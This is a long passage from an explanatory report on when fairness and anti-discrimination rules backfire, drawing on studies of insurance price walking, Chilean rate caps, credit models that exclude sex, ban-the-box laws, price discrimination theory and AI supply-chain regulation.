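Prices were rising across the economy during this period, so the table does not isolate the rule's effect. Every insurer had to follow the rule, so there were no unaffected firms to compare against. Chan and colleagues instead grouped policies by insurer, seller, sales channel and type of cover, and measured how much price walking each group had shown before 2022. They then tested whether prices fell further, relative to other groups, where price walking had been worse.

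Motor insurance prices fell by an average of £6.63 per policy, or a little over 1% of the average premium, with a plausible range of £0.68 to £12.59. The central estimate implies savings of about £1.6 billion over ten years, less than the £2.5 billion the FCA had predicted. In home insurance, Chan and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on average prices.

These estimates combine new and existing customers, so they don't measure how much the intended group gained. The method also can't detect an effect that was the same in every group of policies. If the rule had made all insurers compete less for new customers, for example, prices might have risen everywhere without showing up in the comparison. Other changes around the same time also make the rule's effect harder to isolate. Lockdowns had reduced motor claims before the rule, repair costs jumped afterwards, and the FCA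 introduced a broader duty to treat customers well in July 2023.

Even so, loyal customers probably gained on average. Existing home customers paid the same in pounds as before, although insurers' average expected claims cost rose by 49%, from £92 to £138 per home policy. Some of that rise may come from changes in how insurers calculated expected costs. Existing motor customers' premiums rose far less than new customers' did, and average motor prices were lower than they would otherwise have been.

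Chan and colleagues could not tell whether the gains went to vulnerable people who struggled to shop around or to wealthy people who didn't bother. Some people who lost the introductory prices may have been poor and switched every year because they needed the savings.

Insurers may also have found ways around the rule. A firm can launch a cheap new brand, raise everyone's price once it has attracted enough customers, and then repeat this with another brand. It can also sell new customers a stripped-down policy while keeping existing customers on an expensive one. The number of basic "essentials" car policies on one comparison site almost tripled after the rule began. Chan and colleagues found no general reduction in the features that policies covered, but a quarter of the firms in their sample did not sell essentials policies. They also note that rising living costs may have increased demand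 for cheaper cover. Fairer Finance, which rates financial products, called it "strange" that the FCA had distanced itself from the idea that its rule accelerated the growth in essentials policies.

### Why the results differed

The ban on pricing by sex is most like the earlier monopoly examples, because the group that had been paying less could expect to pay more. In the other three cases, regulators wanted to help a group that was paying more, so a ban could help that group but might not.

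The critics' argument about energy also applies to insurance, since each insurer's rivals would have to offer discounts to win its loyal customers. But insurers had far more reason than energy suppliers to keep competing for new customers. Before the rule, new customers held 38% of the motor policies in the FCA's sample, and price-comparison sites sold 60% of all the motor policies. In home insurance, where Chan and colleagues found no effect on average prices, the figures were 25% and 35%. The rule had its clearest benefit in motor insurance, where more customers were shopping around, but two markets are too few to prove that this was the reason.

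Energy suppliers and drug manufacturers could also withdraw discounts more easily than motor insurers can. An energy supplier that stopped discounting outside its home regions still had most of its customers, and it could use temporary offers when it wanted more. A drug manufacturer could withdraw a hospital's discount and lose only part of that hospital's business. A motor insurer that raised its prices for new customers would soon shrink, because it has to replace the many customers who leave each year. Its easiest way around the FCA's rule is to open another brand, so the rule will protect loyal customers only as long as the regulator compares prices across all of a firm's brands.

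## What happened when lenders and employers were restricted?

Besides limiting price differences, governments may cap the interest rate on loans or forbid lenders and employers to use certain facts about applicants, such as sex or a criminal record. A cap can exclude some borrowers, because some loans stop being profitable at the permitted rate. Lenders and employers who can't use a fact can still approve or refuse applicants, but they have to guess at the missing information, often from the applicant's group.

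None of these restrictions requires equal results across groups, so none is a parity rule. The evidence on caps is still relevant to parity rules, because any rule that makes a group unprofitable to serve can lead to that group's exclusion. The evidence on missing information applies only to input bans, because a parity rule does not take information away from the decision-maker.

### Interest-rate caps in Chile

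Suppose a bank charges two people 45% on a one-year loan of $1,000. The money costs the bank 5%, and a borrower who defaults pays nothing. The first borrower has an 85% chance of repaying, so the bank breaks even at 23.5%. The second has a 75% chance, so the bank breaks even at 40%. If the regulator caps the rate at 35%, the first borrower saves $100 and the second can't get a loan.

Chile lowered its interest rate caps in December 2013, partly to protect low-income borrowers. Before then, banks could charge more than 50% a year on consumer loans below about $8,000. Over the two years after the change, the reform reduced the cap by about 17 percentage points for loans under $2,000 and 24 points for loans between $2,000 and $8,000. The cap on larger loans hardly changed.

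Cuesta and Sepúlveda (2021), in *Price Regulation in Credit Markets*, used records of more than 3.3 million loans signed between 2013 and 2015. Loans of $8,000 to $20,000 served as a comparison group. They split borrowers into lower-risk and higher-risk halves by predicted chance of default.

| | Average rate before | Change in average rate | Change in number of loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $2,000, lower risk | 28.6% | −2.1 points | −12% |
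| Under $2,000, higher risk | 35.3% | −4.3 points | −34% |
| $2,000 to $8,000, lower risk | 21.4% | −0.8 points | −4% (not statistically significant) |
| $2,000 to $8,000, higher risk | 27.8% | −2.5 points | −16% |

The higher-risk half got the largest rate cuts and lost the most loans. Across the regulated market, average rates fell by 9% and the number of loans by 19%, or about 151,000 a year. Some higher-risk people stopped applying, but banks also refused more of those who did apply.

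Judged only by the loans that banks still made, the reform looked successful, partly because riskier borrowers had left. Interest rates were lower, and for loans under $2,000 the share in default within a year fell by more than a fifth. The loss of riskier borrowers also lowered the average interest rate, so the table overstates how much the remaining borrowers saved.

Cuesta and Sepúlveda estimated how much people would pay for credit and simulated the reform to compare the savings with the lost loans. In the simulation, people whose loans the banks would approve under either cap saved an average of $2.59 a month. But across all potential borrowers, consumer surplus fell by an average of $82 a month, with average losses of $39 in the lower-risk half and $130 in the higher-risk half. These losses are measured before people apply, so they include the chance of a refusal. About 82% of people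 could expect to lose, by $100 on average, while 16% could expect to gain, by an average of 32 cents.

The simulation assumes that people know what a loan is worth to them. If some borrowers underestimate the cost of default, as in the earlier lending example, being refused a loan may help them. Cuesta and Sepúlveda also surveyed 1,003 people a bank had turned down at least once. Those who had used bank credit to get through a hard period were 36 percentage points less likely to have left bills unpaid than those who had used other means. This suggests the loans helped, but banks may have lent to households that were already coping better.

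The welfare estimates also changed between versions of the paper. In February 2021, Cuesta and Sepúlveda put the loss at 3.5% of average income and found that the lower cap would reduce welfare even if a single bank controlled the market. In a revision that September, they lowered the estimate to 2.5% of income and found that the same cap would raise welfare in a less competitive market. The revised result fits the two-borrower example better, because a bank with a bigger profit margin can cut its rate further before a loan loses money.

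Both versions found that a cap that rises with the borrower's risk would do less harm. In the February simulation, one such design reduced the average welfare loss by 27%. It keeps more of the risky borrowers in the market by letting banks charge them more, so a rule requiring equal rates would prohibit it.

### Two American comparisons

*Less for You, More for Me* (Chakrabarti, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined usury limits, which cap interest rates. Credit to the riskiest borrowers fell, but credit to lower-risk borrowers grew, which standard price theory does not fully explain. The riskiest borrowers did not become less likely to fall behind on their payments, so losing credit brought no visible improvement in their finances.

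A different restriction on lenders' prices did much better. The CARD Act of 2009 limited US credit card companies' ability to raise a customer's interest rate in response to new information about them. *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market* (2025) estimates that the spread of prices fell by a third. Prices fell for high-risk customers and for those unlikely to leave over a price rise. Prices rose for others, and more than 30% of the safest subprime borrowers faced a price above what they were willing to pay. Even so, the average price fell, and consumer surplus rose at all credit scores.

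Card companies had been using new information partly to find customers who would accept a higher price. Limiting that practice reduced their market power, as the British rule on loyal insurance customers was meant to do. It still drove out some safe borrowers, whose rates rose toward the average, whereas Chile's cap mostly excluded risky borrowers.

### Leaving sex out of a credit model

US law generally bars lenders from using an applicant's sex to decide on a loan. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* explains how this can hurt women. In its example, women repay more reliably than men with the same work experience, but tend to have less experience. Most past borrowers are men, so a model that isn't given an applicant's sex treats a woman with three years' experience much like a man with the same experience.

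To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that among applicants with three years' experience, men have a 76% chance of repaying and women an 86% chance. As in the earlier lending example, the lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default, so it needs a repayment chance above 80% to profit. Of every 100 of these applicants, 80 are men and 20 are women, and the lender's past borrowers had the same mix.

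| | Estimated chance of repaying | Women approved | Men approved | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses sex | Women 86%, men 76% | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Model ignores sex | 78% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model ignores sex, but trains on equal numbers of men and women | 81% for everyone | 20 | 80 | −10 |

When the lender ignores sex, 20 women lose their loans and no men benefit. In the last row, the lender uses sex to correct its training data, but not to judge an applicant. The women regain their loans, but men who are too risky for the lender also get loans. The lender would lose money, so it has little reason to make this correction unless a regulator insists.

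*Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested these choices by simulating lending decisions under three legal regimes, using a large public data set of real borrowers from Home Credit, an international consumer lender. The first regime let the lender collect and use information about borrowers' sex, as in Singapore. The second let it collect the information but not use it to judge individuals, as in Canada and the EU. The third banned both, as in the United States.

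The study measured discrimination by comparing the share of approved women who repay with the share of approved men who do. If approved women repay more often, the lender probably held them to a stricter standard. Removing data on sex from the models increased this measure nearly 2.8 times and reduced profit by about 0.25%, according to INSEAD Knowledge. The 2.8 figure is relative, so it does not show how many women would lose loans.

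Machine-learning models discriminated less than traditional statistical models. But Kelley and colleagues found that excluding sex also changed how the software built and selected its other inputs, so the missing variable was not the only source of harm. Balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data reduced discrimination, with varying losses in accuracy and profit. Using sex to choose the model's general settings also reduced discrimination.

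The most effective correction was for the lender to guess each applicant's sex from other data. The lender could train a separate model to do this in a country where it may collect data on sex, then use the model in a country where it may not. The guesses were up to 91% accurate, and using them cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. Kelley and colleagues present this as legally permissible, though it largely defeats the purpose of a ban on using sex.

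Evidence from actual lending shows that a ban on using race and sex can hurt one protected group and help another. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited a major US online lending platform whose model excluded race and sex, using data on about 80,000 personal loans. The paper judged discrimination by how profitable each group's loans were, and found that the model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and sex would make the model more accurate for both groups, but would tend to improve women's terms and worsen Black borrowers' terms. A regulator therefore can't assume that a more accurate model is better for every group it wants to protect.

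### Bans on asking about criminal records

"Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications, though employers can usually still check later in the hiring process. The laws' main purpose is to help people with records, but many supporters also hoped to increase employment among Black men, who are more likely to have a record.

An employer that can't see whether an applicant has a record may guess from the applicant's race, which a name can suggest. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and it does not require dislike of the group. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 20 in group A and 10 in group B have records. The employer expects to gain 10 by interviewing someone without a record and to lose 30 by interviewing someone with one. If it can ask about records, it interviews only the applicants without one, who number 80 in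 group A and 90 in group B.

After the ban, the employer must judge each group as a whole. If it knows the true figures, it expects an average gain of 2 per interview in group A and 6 in group B, so it interviews everybody and the ban works as intended. But if it wrongly believes that 30 people in group A have records, it expects an average loss of 2 per interview and interviews nobody from that group. The 80 people in group A without records lose their interviews, and the 20 with records gain nothing. Only the 10 people in group B who have records benefit from the ban.

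Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested for this in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after both places adopted such laws. They randomly gave each applicant a typically Black or white name and either a felony conviction or no record. Among employers that asked about records, applicants without a record were 63% more likely to get a callback.

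At employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the law and 43% more after it. Agan and Starr think the best explanation is that employers exaggerate the real difference in conviction rates, as in the second version of the example.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence about callbacks, but the experiment could not show who would eventually have been hired, and it covered only young men applying online in two places. A 43% advantage for white applicants means that Black applicants' callback rate was 70% of theirs, below the four-fifths threshold that US agencies have used to detect adverse impact. An audit of callback rates could therefore have caught the problem that the information ban created, so the experiment is not evidence against parity rules.

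### Did employment fall?

Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen measured employment instead of callbacks in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (2020). They used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, and compared places that adopted these laws at different times. They estimated that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5%.

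Other researchers have since disputed this estimate. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2024), Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in the coding of the laws. The estimate from the Current Population Survey stayed about the same, but the effect was no longer statistically significant in the much larger American Community Survey, where a fall of several percentage points should be easier to detect. Robert Kaestner and Xufei Wang likewise found no systematic effect on less-educated men in *Ban-the-Box Laws* (2024).

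Many of the early laws covered only public employers, which is another reason to doubt a large effect on total employment. The callback experiment and the later employment studies can both be right, because Black applicants may get fewer callbacks from employers that remove the question but still find work elsewhere. The effect may also be too small to detect in a household survey.

The evidence is also mixed for people with criminal records, whom the laws were mainly meant to help. Evan Rose's *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?* (2021) found that Seattle's 2013 law had little or no effect on the employment or earnings of people with records. Terry-Ann Craigie's *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment* (2020) estimated that such laws raised their chance of holding a public-sector job by about 30%, and found no sign of statistical discrimination against young minority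 men. An employer that can still check records before making an offer may reject the same person later, unless it has seen enough to change its mind.

### Bans on credit checks for job applicants

Some US states also restrict employers' use of credit reports. Supporters expected this to help Black jobseekers, who have lower credit scores on average. In *Deleting a Signal* (2016), Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson compared workers covered by the restrictions with other workers. The restrictions reduced Black jobseekers' job-finding rate by roughly 7% to 15%. Black workers who got new jobs were also about 3 percentage points more likely to leave or lose them. The results for white and Hispanic workers were less clear.

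A group can lose from such a ban even if its members have worse credit on average. Bartik and Nelson suggest that employers learned more from credit reports about Black applicants, relative to what they already knew, than about others. A good report helped a strong candidate overcome an employer's low expectations of the group. Without the reports, employers relied more on those expectations and made worse matches, which would explain why more of the new jobs ended.

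Robert Clifford and Daniel Shoag, in *No More Credit Score* (2016), found that employment rose in neighbourhoods with very low credit scores after bans on employer credit checks. Employers also began asking for more education and experience in their job advertisements, and Black workers, whom supporters of the bans had also wanted to help, did relatively worse.

### When a person makes the final decision

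A lender or employer may remove race or sex from the data its software uses but leave the final decision to someone who can still see that information. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2023) shows that this can leave a larger gap between groups than giving the software the information.

In this model, a decision-maker starts with a belief about each group's average and updates it after seeing a prediction. A prediction that ignores group membership can correct the belief about people in general, but it contains no information about the difference between groups, so it does not correct a decision-maker who exaggerates that difference.

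With separate predictions for each group, the expected gap in the final decisions is

(σ²δ + ½nτ²Δ) / (σ² + ½nτ²),

where δ is the gap the decision-maker believed in at first and Δ is the true gap. The number of past cases behind the predictions is n, with half from each group. σ² is the variance of outcomes within a group, and τ² measures how unsure the decision-maker was about each group's average.

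Suppose a loan officer believes that one group scores 10 points higher than the other on a measure of creditworthiness, but the true gap is 2 points. Let σ² = 100, τ² = 25 and n = 40.

| Expected gap in decisions | Prediction ignores group | Prediction uses group |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides alone | 0 | 2 |
| Loan officer decides with the prediction | 10 | 3.3 |

Removing group membership closes the gap if the software decides alone, but leaves it at 10 if the officer decides. More data would bring the officer's gap closer to 2, and with enough data the separate predictions also make the officer's decisions more accurate.

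This depends on the officer holding a mistaken belief and being willing to revise it. Separate predictions would not help against an officer who dislikes the group or ignores the evidence. They would widen the gap if the officer had initially underestimated the true difference.

Gillis and colleagues tried a version of this in an online experiment with 1,241 participants, who made 14,248 guesses. Participants earned rewards for accurately guessing other people's scores on a short maths test. They saw each person's age, sex and education, along with an average score for earlier test-takers. For some participants this average combined men and women, and for others it covered only people of the same sex as the person they were judging.

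Women had done better on the test. When Gillis and colleagues weighted the profiles to match the real mix of test-takers, they found that participants guessed higher scores for men with the combined average. With separate averages, the difference in guesses between men and women was indistinguishable from zero. The results were preliminary, and people guessing a stranger's test score may not behave like loan officers, but the guesses changed in the direction the model predicts.

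Participants who saw the combined average rated men and women of similar age and education about equally. They seem to have missed that educated women, especially older ones, had outperformed educated men, so the cause was not quite the bias in the model. Separate averages made the guesses for these matched profiles more accurate by raising women's guessed scores above men's, which widened the gap between otherwise similar men and women.

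## Where does the comparison between prices and model decisions break down?

Most of the economic theory of how rules backfire is about sellers who set prices. Each part of a seller's problem has a rough counterpart for a deployer whose model approves or refuses people, but none matches exactly.

| Pricing | Model decisions | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Cut-off score | A refused applicant can't get in by paying more |
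| Units sold | Approvals | The number of places may be fixed |
| Consumer surplus | Applicants' benefit | An approval can leave someone worse off |
| Cost of a unit | Expected loss from a default or claim | It differs from person to person |
| Product quality | Accuracy | Applicants don't choose which model judges them |

The pricing models also mostly assume a single, unprejudiced seller that makes its own product. Real deployers have rivals, buy AI models from other companies, and sometimes dislike or misjudge a group. Some of these differences make a fairness rule more likely to backfire, and others less likely.

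### People who can't say no

When a price rises, the customers who leave are those who value the product least. If the delivery company raises the poorer district's price from $40 to $41, a household that cancels loses at most $1 of surplus, because it valued the subscription at no more than $41. A cut-off instead excludes the people who look least profitable to the deployer, and they may have had a lot to gain. In the earlier lending example, each good borrower the lender turned away lost an expected benefit of 0.6, as much as any borrower it kept gained. A rule that backfires by causing refusals can therefore harm each person affected more than one that backfires by raising prices.

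A buyer can also refuse a bad price, while an approved borrower may end up worse off, as the lending example showed. This too makes fairness rules more likely to backfire.

### When some people cost more to serve

A single price raised total welfare in the delivery example partly because a subscription cost the same to supply in both districts. In credit and insurance, the cost depends on the customer. *Monopoly Differential Pricing and Welfare* (Chen and Schwartz, 2013) analyses a monopolist whose costs differ between groups.

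Suppose that in each of two groups, 100 − p people buy at a price of p dollars. Serving a customer costs $20 in one group and $60 in the other.

| | Separate prices | One price |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper group pays | $60 | $70 |
| Costlier group pays | $80 | $70 |
| Cheaper group's surplus | $800 | $450 |
| Costlier group's surplus | $200 | $450 |
| All consumers' surplus | $1,000 | $900 |
| Total welfare | $3,000 | $2,700 |

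The one-price rule still helps the group that was paying more and hurts the group that was paying less, but now consumers as a whole lose, and so does the firm. Total sales stay at 60, but ten of them move from people who cost $20 to serve to people who cost $60. Chen and Schwartz prove that when only costs differ, separate prices raise both total welfare and consumer surplus for a wide range of demand curves. Prices spread out without rising on average, and consumers gain by buying more where the price has fallen and less where it has risen.

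When demand differs as well, the result depends on the relative size of the two differences. Chen and Schwartz show that, with straight-line demand, a one-price rule lowers total welfare if the gap in what the keenest buyers would pay is less than three times the gap in costs. In the delivery example, the keenest buyers would pay $110 in the richer district and $70 in the poorer one, a gap of $40. The council's rule would therefore lower total welfare instead of raising it if the richer district cost over $13.33 more per subscription to supply. The poorer district would lose either way, so the rule would be harder to defend.

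Cost differences also create a danger for the group that pays more. Suppose the costlier group costs $80 to serve instead of $60. With separate prices, it pays $90 and gets $50 of surplus. If the firm must serve both groups at the same price, it charges $75 and loses $5 on every customer in the costlier group. It would earn $1,600 by serving only the cheaper group, compared with $1,250 by serving both. Both groups are willing to pay the same amounts, so the firm can't use a high price to drive away only the costlier one, but it could refuse to cover an area or stop advertising there. In the earlier pricing examples where the seller dropped a group, it kept the group that paid the higher price, whereas here it would profit from dropping that group.

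An auditor must also decide what counts as unequal pricing. Adachi notes in *A sufficient statistics approach for welfare analysis of oligopolistic third-degree price discrimination* that economists have no single definition once costs differ. Some compare prices, others the margin between price and cost, and others the ratio of price to cost. If a firm spends $20 to serve each customer in one group and $60 to serve each customer in another, and charges them $60 and $80, the first group pays less but the firm makes $40 on each of its members, compared with $20 on each member of the second. Charging everyone $70 closes the gap in prices but widens the gap in margins from $20 to $40.

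The EU's ban on pricing insurance by sex, described earlier, shows how one rule can help and hurt the same group. Chen and Schwartz cite a 2013 press report that average British pension payments had risen for women and fallen for men. But equal life insurance premiums would hurt women, because they cost less to cover at a given age.

Charging everyone the same price can raise the average cost per customer if it drives away those who cost less to serve. Suppose one group of 100 drivers costs an insurer $400 each in claims and another group of 100 costs $800 each. A common premium of $600 would cover the claims. But if half the lower-cost drivers respond by giving up their cars, the premium has to rise to about $667. The higher-cost drivers then save $133 instead of $200, and the lower-cost drivers who stay pay even more. This problem is smaller when people have little choice about buying the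 insurance.

The usual argument that equality raises total welfare fails for approvals. A single price allocates goods to the people who value them most, but equal approval rates can move loans from people likely to repay to people likely to default. In the earlier lending example, where the riskier protected applicants had a 72% chance of repaying, equal approval rates reduced the combined benefit to borrowers and the lender from 88 to 67.2.

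### When the number of places is fixed

An employer with 80 vacancies can't hire everyone who could do the job. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups and all are worth hiring, but 20 in the protected group and 60 in the other are especially strong candidates, each worth an extra $10,000 a year to the employer. Without a rule, the employer hires those 80. If it must hire an equal share of each group's applicants, it hires 40 from each, which costs it $200,000 a year.

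The protected group gains 20 jobs and the other group loses 20. The employer still fills every post, because even the weaker candidates are worth more to it than an empty one. So the levelling down in the lending example doesn't happen here, and the two groups can't both lose places. A rule on selection rates is less likely to backfire when good candidates outnumber the places.

But the other group is also certain to lose, and some of its members may belong to groups the regulator wants to protect. A rule that equalises hiring between men and women could lead employers to hire white women in place of Black men. Audits under New York City's hiring-audit law would reveal such a shift, because auditors must compare combinations of sex and race.

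Fixed capacity also changes the argument about prices. An airline that fills every seat sells the same number of tickets whether or not it charges separate prices. Separate prices can raise total welfare only by raising total sales, so a one-price rule that still fills the plane must raise total welfare. But if the single price lies between the two separate ones, passengers who used to get the lower fare pay more.

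### When the deployer has rivals

With several firms in the market, a customer who gets poor terms from one can try another. But a fairness rule can change how hard those firms compete.

*Third-Degree Price Discrimination in Oligopoly* (Corts, 1998) found that charging groups different prices can intensify competition so much that every group pays less. In that case, a one-price rule would raise everyone's price. *Third-degree price discrimination in an oligopolistic market* traces one such case to switching costs, which lead two firms to disagree about which group is more sensitive to price.

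Suppose two gyms stand at opposite ends of a mile-long street, with residents spread evenly between them. Travel costs each resident $60 a month per mile, everyone joins one gym, and extra members cost the gyms nothing. If each gym must charge a single price, both charge $60. If they can set a different price for each half of the street, each charges $40 to people in its own half and $20 to people in the other half, whom it must tempt away from a closer gym. Every resident pays less, and the gyms' profits fall by 44%.

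A one-price rule would triple the price for residents who had switched to the farther gym and raise it by half for the rest, so the gyms would welcome it. Corts notes that firms may want to avoid separate prices for this reason, and can commit to a single price through policies such as "everyday low pricing". Critics of the British electricity rule feared it would soften competition in this way.

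The effect is different if some customers consider only one seller. *Discriminating Against Captive Customers* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2018) models a market where these captive customers pay the monopoly price while others compare offers. Suppose 100 people each value a product at $100, and it costs nothing to make. Half of them know only a large seller, and the other half also know a small one. If the large seller can charge the two groups different prices, it charges its captive customers $100, and competition drives the price for everyone else to zero.

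Under a one-price rule, the large seller can't cut its price to win customers without also charging its captive customers less, so it competes less, and the small seller can charge more too. Both sellers vary their prices between $50 and $100 so that neither can predict the other's price and undercut it. The captive customers pay about $85 on average and the others about $65. If the captive customers are the protected group, the rule helps them, even though the average price across all customers rises from $50 to $75. Armstrong and Vickers find that consumers as a whole do better under one price if the sellers have similar numbers of captive customers, but usually do worse if those numbers are very unequal.

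Cowan (2026), in *Price Discrimination, Competition and Welfare*, studies a firm with a monopoly in one market and rivals in another. Suppose a broadband company is the only supplier in one town and has one rival in a second. At price p, 60 − p households subscribe in each town, and supplying them costs nothing.

| | Separate prices | One price |
|---|---|---|
| Price in the town with no rival | $30 | $24 |
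| Price in the town with a rival | $20 | $24 |
| Consumer surplus, town with no rival | $450 | $648 |
| Consumer surplus, town with a rival | $800 | $648 |
| Total welfare | $2,950 | $3,024 |

The company sells less in the competitive town to keep its price up in the captive town, which leaves its rival with two-thirds of the competitive town's customers. The captive town still gains more than the competitive town loses. Cowan shows that charging one price raises total welfare for a very wide range of demand curves, whereas with an ordinary monopolist welfare can rise or fall.

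The rule's effect depends on its wording, though. If the second town has two or more rivals, the company does best to stop selling there. The rule still works if it ties the company's price in the first town to the market price in the second. But if it applies only to places where the company sells, the company can leave the second town and charge $30 in the first. With two rivals, the second town's price would then rise from $15 to $20, and nobody would pay less. Cowan also finds cases where a company with a single rival would leave the second town to that rival, creating a monopoly in each town, but these require unusual demand curves or very similar products.

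A one-price rule can also attract new competitors. *Price Discrimination, Competition and Regulation* (Armstrong and Vickers, 1993) found that banning separate prices tends to encourage entry, because a dominant firm can no longer cut its price only where a newcomer appears. Prices might then fall in both markets. In the broadband example, suppose the rival hasn't yet entered the second town and would have to spend $500 to do so. Without the rule, it would earn $400 there, so it stays out and both towns pay $30. With the rule, it would earn $576, so it enters and both towns pay $24.

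Every subscriber gains in this case, but total welfare falls because entry costs $500 and adds only $324 of welfare before subtracting that cost. A regulator who looked only at total welfare would reject a rule that helped both groups of customers.

Competition can make a one-price rule more or less likely to backfire. If a group pays more because it has no alternatives, the rule usually helps it. If rival firms have been offering a group discounts to win its business, the rule may end the discounts and raise other people's prices as well.

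### When the deployer buys its model

Having several lenders helps a wrongly refused applicant only if the lenders make different mistakes. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) describes two lenders that each have plenty of data on group A but buy the same outside model for group B. Suppose every model wrongly refuses 20% of good borrowers, so both lenders would pass an equal opportunity audit. In group A, the lenders' mistakes are unrelated, so only 4% of good borrowers receive no offer from either lender. In group B, both lenders refuse the same people, so 20% receive no offer.

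Enforcing equal opportunity can even create this gap. Suppose the shared model had wrongly refused only 4% of good borrowers in group B. Each lender would have failed an audit for favouring that group, even though 96% of good borrowers in both groups could have got a loan somewhere in the market. If the lenders comply by having the shared model refuse 20% of group B's good borrowers, each lender passes its audit, but only 80% of good borrowers in group B can now get a loan, compared with 96% in group A. In experiments with data from Lending Club, a lending platform, Gradwohl and colleagues found that adjusting each lender's model for fairness often made the market less fair.

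More competition can still help on balance. *Systemic Fairness* (2023) finds that the gap in approvals between qualified people in different groups is smaller with several firms than with one. This is because a second firm with a lower cut-off accepts some people the first turned away. The benefit shrinks if the second firm has bought the first firm's model.

When a deployer buys a model, two companies also share the work of improving it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a deployer that adapts it. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. In a version of one of the paper's examples, revenue equals the product's safety score and each company gets half. Each company's cost is the square of its own contribution to safety, divided by 100.

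| | No rule | Deployer must reach 49 | Developer must reach 50 and deployer 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's contribution | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Deployer's contribution | 25 | 49 | 50 |
| Final safety | 50 | 49 | 100 |
| Developer's profit | 18.75 | 24.50 | 25 |
| Deployer's profit | 18.75 | 0.49 | 25 |

When the rule covers only the deployer, the developer can stop contributing, because it knows the deployer will do the work to reach 49. In this example, any requirement between 37.5 and 50 reduces safety, and the lowest requirements in that range reduce it most. A requirement of 50 or more can't reduce it.

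Requirements on both companies can double safety and raise both companies' profits. Each company would like the other to contribute more, since it gets half the extra revenue, but without a rule neither can rely on the other's promise. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the two share revenue and costs rise in this way, some weak rule on the deployer alone will backfire and some pair of rules will benefit both companies.

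Their model is about safety, though they suggest the results may apply to other qualities with a similar structure. Whether they apply to fairness depends largely on whether customers already pay for it. If customers don't, neither company has much reason to invest in fairness without a rule, so a weak rule has little investment to undermine.

Other rules can also weaken a deployer's reason to improve a model it has bought. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, consider deployers that pay a developer to train its model further on their own data. Policies that push down the deployers' prices make this training less profitable, so quality may fall. They help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Policies that make deployers compete on quality, such as stopping them from exaggerating what their products can do, always help consumers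 in the paper's economic model.

The developer's choices also limit what a deployer can achieve. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Supply Chains* that if a developer trains a model to satisfy one measure of fairness, a deployer can undo this through further training, but only by doing worse on its other aims. They also simulated chains of models in which each company explains only its own part. The combined explanation may be a wrongly refused applicant's only guide to what went wrong. It became less accurate as the chain grew longer, and people who followed it would have had to change more about themselves to get a different decision.

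Regulators may struggle to tell which company caused the discrimination. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that it may come from the original model, the deployer's changes or misuse, and proposes that developers disclose whom they supply. The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to model developers, system providers and deployers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider must help it comply. This division of duties is closer to the two-sided rule in the example than a duty on the deployer alone would be.

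### When the deployer is prejudiced or mistaken

Suppose the lender from the earlier example dislikes the protected group and treats each loan to one of its members as if it cost an extra 0.3. As before, the lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default. Of the group's 100 applicants, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, but now the other 80 have an 84% chance. An unprejudiced lender would approve all 100, but this one approves only the best 20, along with 60 good borrowers from the other group.

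If a regulator requires equal approval rates, the lender makes 40 more loans to the protected group rather than turn away good borrowers in the other group. The protected group's expected benefit rises from 12 to 26.4. The lender's profit also rises, from 40 to 48, because the rule stops it from acting on a prejudice that was costing it money.

An auditor would have trouble distinguishing this lender from an unprejudiced one whose 80 riskier applicants have a 72% chance of repaying. Both approve 20% of the protected group and 60% of the other, and the borrowers they approve repay equally often. Yet requiring equal approval rates more than doubles the protected group's benefit in one case and cuts it by 40% in the other. The lenders differ in the people they refused, who have no repayment records. If this lender must disclose its model, the auditor may at least discover that it refused people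 it expected to repay.

A mistaken lender wouldn't reveal itself in this way. If its model put the 80 applicants' chance of repaying at 72% when the true figure was 84%, it would refuse them without any prejudice. A rule that made it lend to some of them would give it the repayment records it lacked. It might then keep lending to the group after the rule ended, whereas a prejudiced lender would go back to refusing them.

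Competitors might seek out customers whom a prejudiced or mistaken lender turns away, but not if they have bought a model with the same error. A fairness rule is therefore less likely to backfire when a lender is prejudiced or underestimates customers, especially where the whole market relies on the same few models.

Errors can also favour the protected group, as they did for Black borrowers on the US lending platform described earlier.

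### What surplus leaves out

Consumer surplus doesn't measure humiliation, or how unequal terms affect other people's view of a group. The philosopher Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans some of them by treating them as having less worth than others. People treated this way may be wronged even if they lose no money.

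On this view, equal treatment is something like an equal vote. If a government gave each member of one group half a vote and paid them for the other half, most people would consider this unjust, however large the payment. Similarly, a group might reasonably prefer equal terms to separate terms that would leave it better off.

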